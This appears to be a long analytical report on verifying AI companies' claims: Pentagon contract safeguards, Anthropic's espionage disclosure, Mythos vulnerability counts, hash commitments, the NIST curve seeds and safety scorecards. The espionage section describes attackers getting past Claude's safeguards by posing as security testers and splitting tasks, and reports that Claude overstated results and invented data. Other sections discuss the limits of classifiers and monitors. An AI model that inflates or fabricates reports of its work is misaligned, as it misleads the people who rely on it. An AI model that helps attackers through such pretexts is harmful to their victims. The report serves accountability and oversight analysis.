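OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The only sign of this in the published text is the date of Directive 3000.09, which appears in a sentence about testing, not in the prohibition itself. Wording that covers the other laws and policies may be in an unpublished clause, which OpenAI could easily release.

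OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. A model in the cloud can't control a drone that has lost its data link, but it can still help choose targets. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven system.

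### What counts as lawful surveillance

The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) noted that this clause didn't cover public information. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that the government can lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers, and that using AI to analyze huge amounts of it could amount to mass surveillance.

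Altman replied that OpenAI and the Pentagon "got comfortable with the contractual language" and that Anthropic may have wanted more operational control. The Pentagon told Axios that it does not engage in "unlawful domestic surveillance", but the critics worried about surveillance that is lawful. OpenAI had been reassured by the Pentagon's view that mass domestic surveillance is illegal. That view addresses the critics' concern only if the Pentagon counts analyzing purchased data as mass surveillance.

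Altman later admitted that the deal had been "rushed". After a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March. The new text says the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence extends the prohibition to deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data, which answers much of Jain's objection.

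Fortune (2026) reported that Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new language a "significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it didn't address autonomous weapons. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, was more skeptical. She argued that the opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", tie the prohibition to laws that the Pentagon itself interprets. She also warned that "intentionally" might exclude information about Americans the system produces as a by-product of a broader task. The second sentence doesn't fix this, because it covers only "deliberate" tracking.

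It is also unclear when the amendment took effect. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the language but hadn't formally signed it.

The promise about the NSA is harder to assess because OpenAI didn't publish any contract text for it. OpenAI's page says serving such agencies would require "a new agreement". Altman's post, as quoted by Townhall, says it would take only "a follow-on modification to our contract", which the two sides could sign without announcing it. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models in its Top Secret cloud, and neither statement makes clear whether the promise covers those sales.

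### Who decides, and who would notice

The Pentagon says it must decide what its AI tools can safely do, according to a March summary of its position by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The clauses OpenAI published don't give that decision to anyone else, and Altman told OpenAI's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

OpenAI says it could end the contract if it thought the Pentagon had broken the terms. Tillipman objects that by then the misuse would already have happened. She also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it during operations. Other remedies depend on the type of contract. Ordinary federal contracts have a standard disputes process, but the contractor usually has to keep working during the dispute and seek money later. Press reports suggest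 these AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, which have only the dispute procedures the two sides negotiate.

OpenAI's technical controls could matter more than any of this, because they might stop a forbidden use before it happens. The company says its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring it runs around the model, will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. The stack includes classifiers, programs that label requests or answers as acceptable or not.

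A classifier may detect a request to track someone's movements, but it can't determine from the request alone whether the person is an American, how the agency obtained the data, or what legal authority the agency has. Under a contract that permits lawful uses, whether the use is a breach depends on those facts. OpenAI's staff with security clearances could ask about them, but OpenAI hasn't explained how much those staff can see or whether the Pentagon has to answer.

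They also couldn't read everything. The War Department says staff entered tens of millions of prompts in five months on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which is more than 100,000 a day. Classified use is presumably smaller, but reviewers would still need software to choose what they read. If they found a breach, secrecy rules would probably stop them from telling the public.

The contract might not let OpenAI block a lawful request. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman asks which term would prevail if OpenAI's filters refused something the lawful-use clause allows. The published text doesn't settle this.

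### Were Anthropic's two restrictions always there?

Amodei wrote that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons "have never been included in our contracts with the Department of War". That would be literally true even if the contracts never mentioned either subject. Anthropic made a stronger claim in its complaint, that its usage policy "has always prohibited" both.

The stronger claim is probably true. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the Pentagon's version of the policy had contained both restrictions "at all times". The finding rests on an Anthropic declaration, but the government's silence is stronger evidence here than it was on the question of who was first. The government had access to its own contracts and a strong reason to challenge the claim, because the judge relied on the restrictions having been in place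 for two years when she rejected the government's case. The Pentagon had also demanded in fall 2025 that Anthropic remove its usage restrictions, which would make little sense if there weren't any.

The appeals court that later ruled for the Pentagon also said Anthropic had kept both prohibitions in its contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the two courts' accounts aren't fully independent, just as they weren't on the date of the Pentagon's first use of Claude.

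It is unclear which contracts contained the restrictions. Before Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office in July 2025, the military got Claude through other companies. Those companies agreed to Anthropic's policy, but their own contracts with the Pentagon may or may not have included the same restrictions.

Even if the restrictions were always in place, that doesn't show that the Pentagon always obeyed them. The court called them "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic can't enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon uses Claude.

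The Pentagon and Anthropic also disputed who could grant exceptions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He considered this a role for Anthropic in approving operations, but it could also be read as an offer to relax a prohibition in an emergency.

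### Which company had the better safeguards?

OpenAI wrote that other AI companies had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. This is largely accurate for Anthropic. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that only records risk scores, and Anthropic can't see them. Claude Gov still has some of the other protections, such as training meant to make it follow human values. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which had reason to stress its lack of control because the Pentagon was alleging that it could sabotage its models.

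Anthropic's written terms look stronger, because they prohibited the two uses whether or not those uses were lawful. OpenAI has the better technical safeguards if its systems work as described, but that part of its agreement is the hardest for outsiders to check.

The fact that OpenAI got a deal with the Pentagon is only weak evidence about how strong its safeguards are. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes how observers who hadn't seen the contracts guessed that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker than Anthropic's, because Hegseth had accepted them after refusing Anthropic's. But on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of an agreement and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon may therefore have been close to accepting terms that Anthropic could accept too, though the public doesn't know what was in that draft.

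A reporter could fairly write, "OpenAI says its Pentagon contract has more safeguards than Anthropic's. OpenAI has published some clauses, which allow all lawful uses with certain limits. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses outright, but the company had no technical way to enforce those bans."

### The agreements of spring 2026

OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Google's deal for classified work, reported in late April, seems to have different terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety systems with Google's agreement to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

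The Information, a technology news site, first reported Google's deal with the government, and a Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post quotes the contract. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It is unclear whether that last phrase applies only to weapons or also to surveillance, which would permit mass surveillance under human oversight. "Should not" may also be weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's contract. Under another clause, Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful decisions about operations.

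Reuters could not confirm The Information's account, so these quotations are weaker evidence than clauses that a company publishes itself. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticized the deal for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Criticizing his own employer makes him more credible, but he may have relied on the same report.

The Pentagon disclosed even less about the eight agreements it announced on 1 May. The War Department's press release gives only one term of use, "lawful operational use". Oracle (2026) shortened this to "lawful use" in its own announcement. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon also didn't disclose how much, if anything, it was paying the companies. One of them, Reflection, had not yet released a model to the public.

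In her letter of 6 July, Warren wrote that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard. She asked for the full text of all eight and any differences between them. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms it had refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's contract had changed since February. The answers would settle much of what outsiders can't check.

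### What to ask for

Before accepting that one contract is safer than another, a reader should ask for:

- The full text of both contracts, with signed and dated amendments and any usage policies they incorporate.
- The contracts with resellers and military contractors such as Palantir and Microsoft, which may have different limits.
- The definitions of "domestic surveillance" and "autonomous weapons", and the Pentagon's legal view on analyzing purchased data about Americans.
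- The clauses on disputes and termination, and any clause on whether the developer's filters may block a lawful request.
- A description of what the developer can see on the classified network, with test results for its classifiers.
- The duties of the developer's cleared staff, including whom they can tell about a breach.
- If the contracts have to stay secret, a review of the full text by independent lawyers who can publish their conclusions, which some analysts and OpenAI employees have called for.

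## Checking claims about cyberattacks stopped and vulnerabilities found

How well outsiders can check a security claim depends on who else has the evidence. Anthropic's 2025 report of a Chinese espionage campaign relies on usage logs that only Anthropic holds. Anthropic's 2026 claim to have found thousands of software flaws is easier to check, because the people who maintain the software can examine the code. Its solution to an old puzzle about US cryptography standards is the easiest to check, because anyone can rerun the calculation.

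### The espionage campaign

Amodei wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. He probably meant, at least in part, a campaign the company had disclosed three months earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

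Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts it had identified and notified authorities and affected organizations. It confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

Closing an account stops someone from using Claude, but it doesn't remove them from a network they have already entered. Anthropic also found signs that the group had given other teams lasting access. So even if the report is entirely correct, Anthropic stopped the group's use of Claude but probably not the whole espionage operation.

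Anthropic says Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work on its own. It inferred this from the rate of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, and from how much more data Claude took in than it wrote. No person works that fast, so the pace is good evidence of automation. But an ordinary script can work that fast too, so the pace alone doesn't show how many of the decisions the model made.

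Anthropic gave two examples of how Claude and people divided the work. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the work. The human share of the time in these examples is about 1% to 14%, so Anthropic's overall estimate of 10 to 20% doesn't look exaggerated.

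The bigger uncertainty is which work to count in the total. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the work done in Claude. People also built the software that directed Claude, and they may have done other work elsewhere. If Claude worked for 100 hours and people supervised it for 10, Claude's share of the hours would be 91%. If those people had also spent 200 hours building the software, it would be 32%.

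The report is more believable because Anthropic admits in it that Claude often overstated its results and occasionally invented data, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check Claude's claims, which suggests that the attack was less autonomous than the percentage implies.

Anthropic called the campaign "what we believe is the first documented case" of a cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. Like the claim about classified networks, whether this is true depends mostly on what others had done before. The word "documented" makes the claim harder to refute, since an earlier attack that nobody wrote about wouldn't disprove it.

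### What the espionage report left out

Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces of the attack. It also didn't explain why it thought the group was Chinese or worked for a state.

Such traces, which security specialists call indicators of compromise, include the attackers' tools and the addresses of the computers they used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, explains that other organizations can compare indicators with their own records to find out whether the same group attacked them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign counterparts had recently published detailed indicators for a different Chinese espionage campaign.

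Many researchers were skeptical. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some called the report "made up" and others thought Anthropic had overstated the incident. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* described disagreement about how autonomous the operation was. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. PC Gamer took his comments from Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), so the two articles count as one critic on this point.

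The critics didn't have the logs either, so they could show that the report lacked proof but not that it was false. Inventing the attack would have been risky for Anthropic, because it said it had informed authorities, industry partners and affected organizations, any of whom could have contradicted it.

Anthropic didn't say in the report why it withheld these details, but some reasons are plausible. Victims often want privacy, and explaining how the company identified the group would help the group hide next time. Details of the tools might have been less useful than usual, because the group relied mainly on open-source programs that many legitimate testers use. These reasons are weaker for the addresses of the attackers' computers, which defenders could have searched for. They also don't explain why Anthropic gave no general account of its grounds for blaming China, such as an overlap with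 a known group's targets.

Even the group's name, GTG-1002, is hard for outsiders to use when checking the attribution. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) explains that GTG labels are the company's internal names. If Anthropic linked GTG-1002 to a group that governments or other security companies already track, outsiders could compare the attribution with independently collected evidence.

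The best confirmation would come from someone with evidence of the attack independent of Anthropic's. A victim's records could confirm the dates and the speed of the intrusion, though probably not which AI model was behind it. A government might have its own intelligence about who employed the operators. A later official statement would help only if it drew on evidence like this instead of on Anthropic's report. Anthropic's S-1 also mentions the attack, but it is the company's own filing, so it isn't independent confirmation.

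### The claim of thousands of flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Roughly 50 organizations got access, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic had identified "thousands" of high- or critical-severity flaws. They could describe very few of them, because the software's maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1%.

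The figure was partly an extrapolation. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the same rate applied to the other findings, there would be more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But Anthropic sent the most serious findings to the contractors, so the 198 may not have been typical.

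flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, points out that the model's 244-page system card, a technical document published at launch, contained no count of the flaws. That was a good reason for caution in April, but much more evidence has appeared since. On a public dashboard covering Mythos and other Claude models, Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November.

| Stage | Number | Who vouches for it |
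|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 | Only Claude |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Six firms that Anthropic engaged |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | The firms for 1,862, only Anthropic for 3,225 |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers who replied, not necessarily to agree |
| Fixed | 629 | Maintainers who changed their software |

The firms confirmed that 94.2% of the findings they reviewed were real, but that includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Almost two thirds of the reports went to maintainers without this outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The 629 fixes are the strongest evidence, since maintainers have little reason to repair code that isn't broken. The number of real flaws is probably far higher, because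 the count of fixes grows more slowly than the other counts.

These totals make it very likely that Claude models have found thousands of real flaws. They don't prove the April claim, which covered only serious flaws found by Mythos. Readers can filter the dashboard's counts by severity, and the outside firms' ratings are the best ones to use. The dashboard covers only open-source software, but Carlini and colleagues also counted flaws in commercial products, so readers still can't check part of their claim.

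Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the dashboard in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, about three weeks after it opened in May. He found that the dashboard listed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic's announcement had mentioned 88 published advisories. It also left out a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicized in April. Several fixes seemed to predate Anthropic's reports, so other people may have found those flaws first. Garrity also noted that Anthropic had admitted Claude rated flaws as more severe than human reviewers did, which makes the 89% agreement from April look less reliable.

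Anthropic has dealt with some of this. By November the FreeBSD flaw was on the dashboard, and the number of advisories and similar identifiers had reached 733. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered three of its totals that month, including the number of flaws reported, mainly because many findings were duplicates. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but earlier totals were too high.

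Outside copies of such figures are useful because a company can edit its own page. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a public security mailing list, gives the total on 22 May as 1,596 reported flaws. Anyone can compare later versions of the page with that message.

### How a hash fixes a finding in time

A company that finds a flaw can't responsibly publish it before there is a fix, because attackers would use it. But if the company waits, outsiders can't tell whether it had the finding when it said it did. The company can solve this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the finding right away, which outsiders can check against the finding itself once it is released.

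A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work out the file from the string or to make two files that share a string. Anthropic uses it as follows:

1. It writes a document *D* describing the flaw and computes the hash *H*(*D*).
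2. It publishes *H*(*D*), which reveals nothing useful about the flaw.
3. After the maintainers have had time to fix the flaw, it publishes *D*.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of *D* and compare it with the string from step 2.

If the strings match, Anthropic already had exactly that document when the hash appeared. Each document on the dashboard includes the project, the flaw's location and the steps to reproduce it, so Anthropic can't start with a vague guess and fill in the details later.

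Before step 4, a hash proves very little. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Even after a match, someone still has to reproduce the flaw to show that it is real. A match also doesn't show that the flaw is serious, that nobody found it earlier, or that Claude found it without help.

Anthropic takes the "date committed" for each hash from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the company computed or published the hash. An outsider can rely only on the earliest date on which somebody else saved a copy of the page.

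A company could also publish hashes of thousands of guesses and later reveal only the good ones. Anthropic guards against this by promising never to remove a hash and to mark any it withdraws. Outsiders can therefore count how many it never reveals, provided they keep old copies of the list to check that none have disappeared. The 7,349 entries don't correspond to 7,349 separate flaws, because some are duplicates and editing a document creates a new entry.

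Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal the documents behind their April hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw. For any flaw Anthropic had reported by 7 April, that deadline passed by 20 August, so a checker can now see whether the company kept its promise.

### What outside tests of Mythos found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results from tests that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, ran itself. In one set of exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude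 Opus 4.6, the next best model.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos. With only ten attempts each, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the first simulation.

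The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The tests also don't confirm how many flaws Anthropic found, because they measure what the model can do.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides better evidence on numbers. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos. The public security notices seemed to contradict this, because their three group entries for flaws Mozilla had found internally totaled 316. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that those entries also include flaws found by other methods. It rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as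 low. In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

Mozilla works with Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral party. But more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which they probably wouldn't have done if the flaws weren't real. Mozilla also made 12 of its normally confidential reports public, so other specialists can judge them. Mozilla rates flaws by the kind of crash they cause, so a "high" rating doesn't mean it had a working attack. Attackers usually have to combine several flaws to take over the browser.

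Retellings have blurred the difference between a flaw and an attack. Schneier on Security wrote that Mythos turned flaws it had found in Firefox into 181 "usable attacks". According to Carlini and colleagues, an older model had found those flaws and Mozilla had already fixed them. The attacks also worked only in a test setup without the browser's sandbox, which limits what a compromised web page can reach.

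Mozilla's count doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Mythos. Mozilla partly credited better software for directing the models, and it had already found many flaws with Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, raises the same problem more broadly. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But spending on the search had also jumped, because Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending.

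Some experts saw nothing special in Mythos's ability to find flaws. AISLE, a startup that also looks for vulnerabilities, claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That may be less impressive because recognizing a flaw is easier if someone has already picked out the right piece of code. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, saw "no evidence" that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. However, the maintainers had reportedly already scanned curl with several AI tools, so there may have been little left to find.

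The evidence that Mythos was ahead of other models is stronger for turning flaws into attacks than for finding them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build attacks, and estimated that Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Mythos was therefore probably the best model at building attacks when it came out, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was uniquely good at finding flaws.

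### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that help secure much of the web. Each curve comes from a "seed", a long number that a hash function turns into part of the curve's definition. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some cryptographers worried that it had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness. The suspicion was reasonable because the NSA did put a backdoor in a different cryptographic tool (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*).

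The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds by hashing a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023 Filippo Valsorda, who writes about cryptography, announced a prize for finding the original text. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the seeds came from timestamps instead.

A program used the current time in seconds to start a standard random number generator. It then took 20 bytes of output as a possible seed for the curve. If the resulting curve broke the rules, it rejected those bytes and tried the next 20. Valsorda (2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*) wrote his own version of the program to verify the claim and paid the prize, which the winners gave to charity.

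A match could hardly be a coincidence. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, or about 10⁴⁸. The timestamps fall in 1997 and 1998, which contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the program had tried a million seeds for each second, the chance that a seed made some other way would match one of them is less than 1 in 10³⁴.

Two of the solvers had ties to the puzzle: Steve Weis had written a well-known investigation of the seeds, and Amir Omidi had helped to fund the prize. In the espionage case, ties like these would be a good reason to ask for another witness, but they don't matter here because the calculation gives the same result no matter who runs it. Valsorda had also set the problem three years earlier, so Anthropic couldn't choose an easy one.

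The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason for the missing half. The NSA could also have run the program several times and kept the curves it preferred. But it would have been choosing from a far smaller set than critics had feared, so a deliberate weakness is now much less likely, though not impossible.

The calculation also doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic credits Claude in its headline, while Valsorda credits ten named people at Anthropic. An outsider would need Anthropic's logs to settle this, and also to check the claim that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the espionage work. Outsiders can rerun a calculation or inspect a flaw in public code, but only the company can see who used its model and what they asked it to do. When Anthropic announces the next espionage campaign, it could publish a hash of the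 relevant logs the same day. The hash wouldn't prove who the attackers were, but an investigator who later got to read the logs could use it to check whether Anthropic had changed them since the announcement.

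## Checking claims of safety leadership from public records

There is no agreed measure of "leading on safety", so checking such a claim means comparing a company's dated promises with its observable actions. By this test, the best-known developers have a mixed record. Anthropic and OpenAI do better than most rivals on outside scorecards, but the scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI reportedly fell far short of one prominent safety promise, and Anthropic weakened another.

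Some of Anthropic's claims about itself are too vague to test. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit", but nobody can disprove that a company tried. He made a stronger claim in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. A checker can ask for a list of those occasions, because each should have a date, a decision and a record of what the company gave up.

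To check a promise, it helps to write down its exact words, its date, the act that would keep it, the deadline, and who could see the act. A promise to publish test results before each release provides all five, but "We take safety seriously" doesn't specify an act. Checking a claim to lead, like checking a claim to be first, requires the same list for every rival, which is roughly what the scorecards try to provide.

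### What three scorecards measure

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

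In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangers and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

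Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, covering topics such as training data sources, energy use and outside risk testing. They asked companies to report on their own practices, but gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

| Company | Safety grade, July 2026 | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Transparency out of 100, December 2025 |
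|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 80% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 83% | Middle group |
| Google | C (2.01) | 77% | Middle group |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 73% | Not scored |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 67% | Middle group |
| Amazon | Not graded | 67% | Middle group |
| IBM | Not graded | 53% | 95 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Not scored | Not scored |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | Not scored | Middle group |
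| xAI | F (0.65) | Not scored | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Not scored | Middle group |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not scored | Bottom group |
| Apple | Not graded | 13% | Not scored |

The middle group averaged 36 for transparency, and the bottom group averaged 15. The eight companies from the White House study that are not in the table scored between 37% and 50%.

### How far the scores reward publishing

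The transparency index measures disclosure and is not presented as a safety ranking. IBM's score of 95 shows that the company is unusually open, but it isn't evidence that its models are unusually safe. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which probably put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

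The White House study comes closer to measuring conduct, but it counts only conduct that companies have documented. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't say so publicly scores zero, the same as one that doesn't guard them. Some points were also very easy to earn. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking them. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

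The safety index uses a wider range of evidence, including journalism and benchmark tests run by outside researchers. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Two of the index's ten indicators for information sharing also reward cooperation with the institute. One rewards answering its survey, and the other rewards endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organized.

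Anthropic's lead in the index doesn't depend on that domain. Its letter grades in the other five average about 2.4, compared with 2.0 for OpenAI and 1.8 for Google DeepMind, which is the same order as in the full index.

Scorecards also contain ordinary mistakes. The text of the White House study gives Palantir 0% for protecting model weights and an average of 17% across all companies, but the tables give 100% and 23%. The change in Palantir's score accounts for the whole difference between the averages. Anyone quoting a company's score should check the underlying entries, which the researchers have released.

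Companies rarely answer such scores point by point. After an earlier edition of the safety index, in July 2025, Google DeepMind told The Guardian that the index didn't take account of all the company's safety work. That is probably true of any scorecard based on public evidence, and a company can fix it by publishing more. Some companies had published accounts of how they kept the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of them. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing it with other companies and governments, but the researchers required more than public disclosure. Salesforce cited a program that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but didn't specify that the program covered AI systems. Anthropic has a web page that lists what it has done to meet each of its voluntary commitments. The researchers praised the format but didn't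 treat the page as proof that Anthropic had kept the commitments.

### Where the rankings disagree

OpenAI beat Anthropic in the White House study by one indicator out of 30. That lead means very little, since the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of entries. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the transparency index looks firmer, because Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough on almost every indicator where OpenAI did, and on others where OpenAI didn't.

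One of the two exceptions was whether the company runs a public program that pays people for finding flaws in its AI model. Anthropic got full marks for such programs in the White House study. The studies covered different dates and used slightly different questions, so both results may be right. But a headline could accurately say either that independent researchers found that Anthropic rewards people who report flaws or that they found it doesn't disclose enough about this. The two studies also share authors and a similar method, so they are less independent of each other than they look.

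The safety index's reviewers may have judged military work unevenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, but the reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic. They criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a deadly strike on a school in Iran. Amodei has said he doesn't know how the military used Claude in that case.

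A company can also rank first on safety without being safe. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed it four months after his institute's index put Anthropic first. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic came first with a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety.

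The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says the center led the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They include Nobel laureates, but also a co-founder of xAI, who now runs another AI company. The signatures show that many people hold an opinion, but few of them are likely to have inside knowledge of Anthropic.

A reporter could fairly write that Anthropic "received the highest grade, a C+, among nine companies in a July 2026 index based mainly on public information". That is a much narrower claim than "Anthropic leads the industry on safety".

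### OpenAI's promise of computing power

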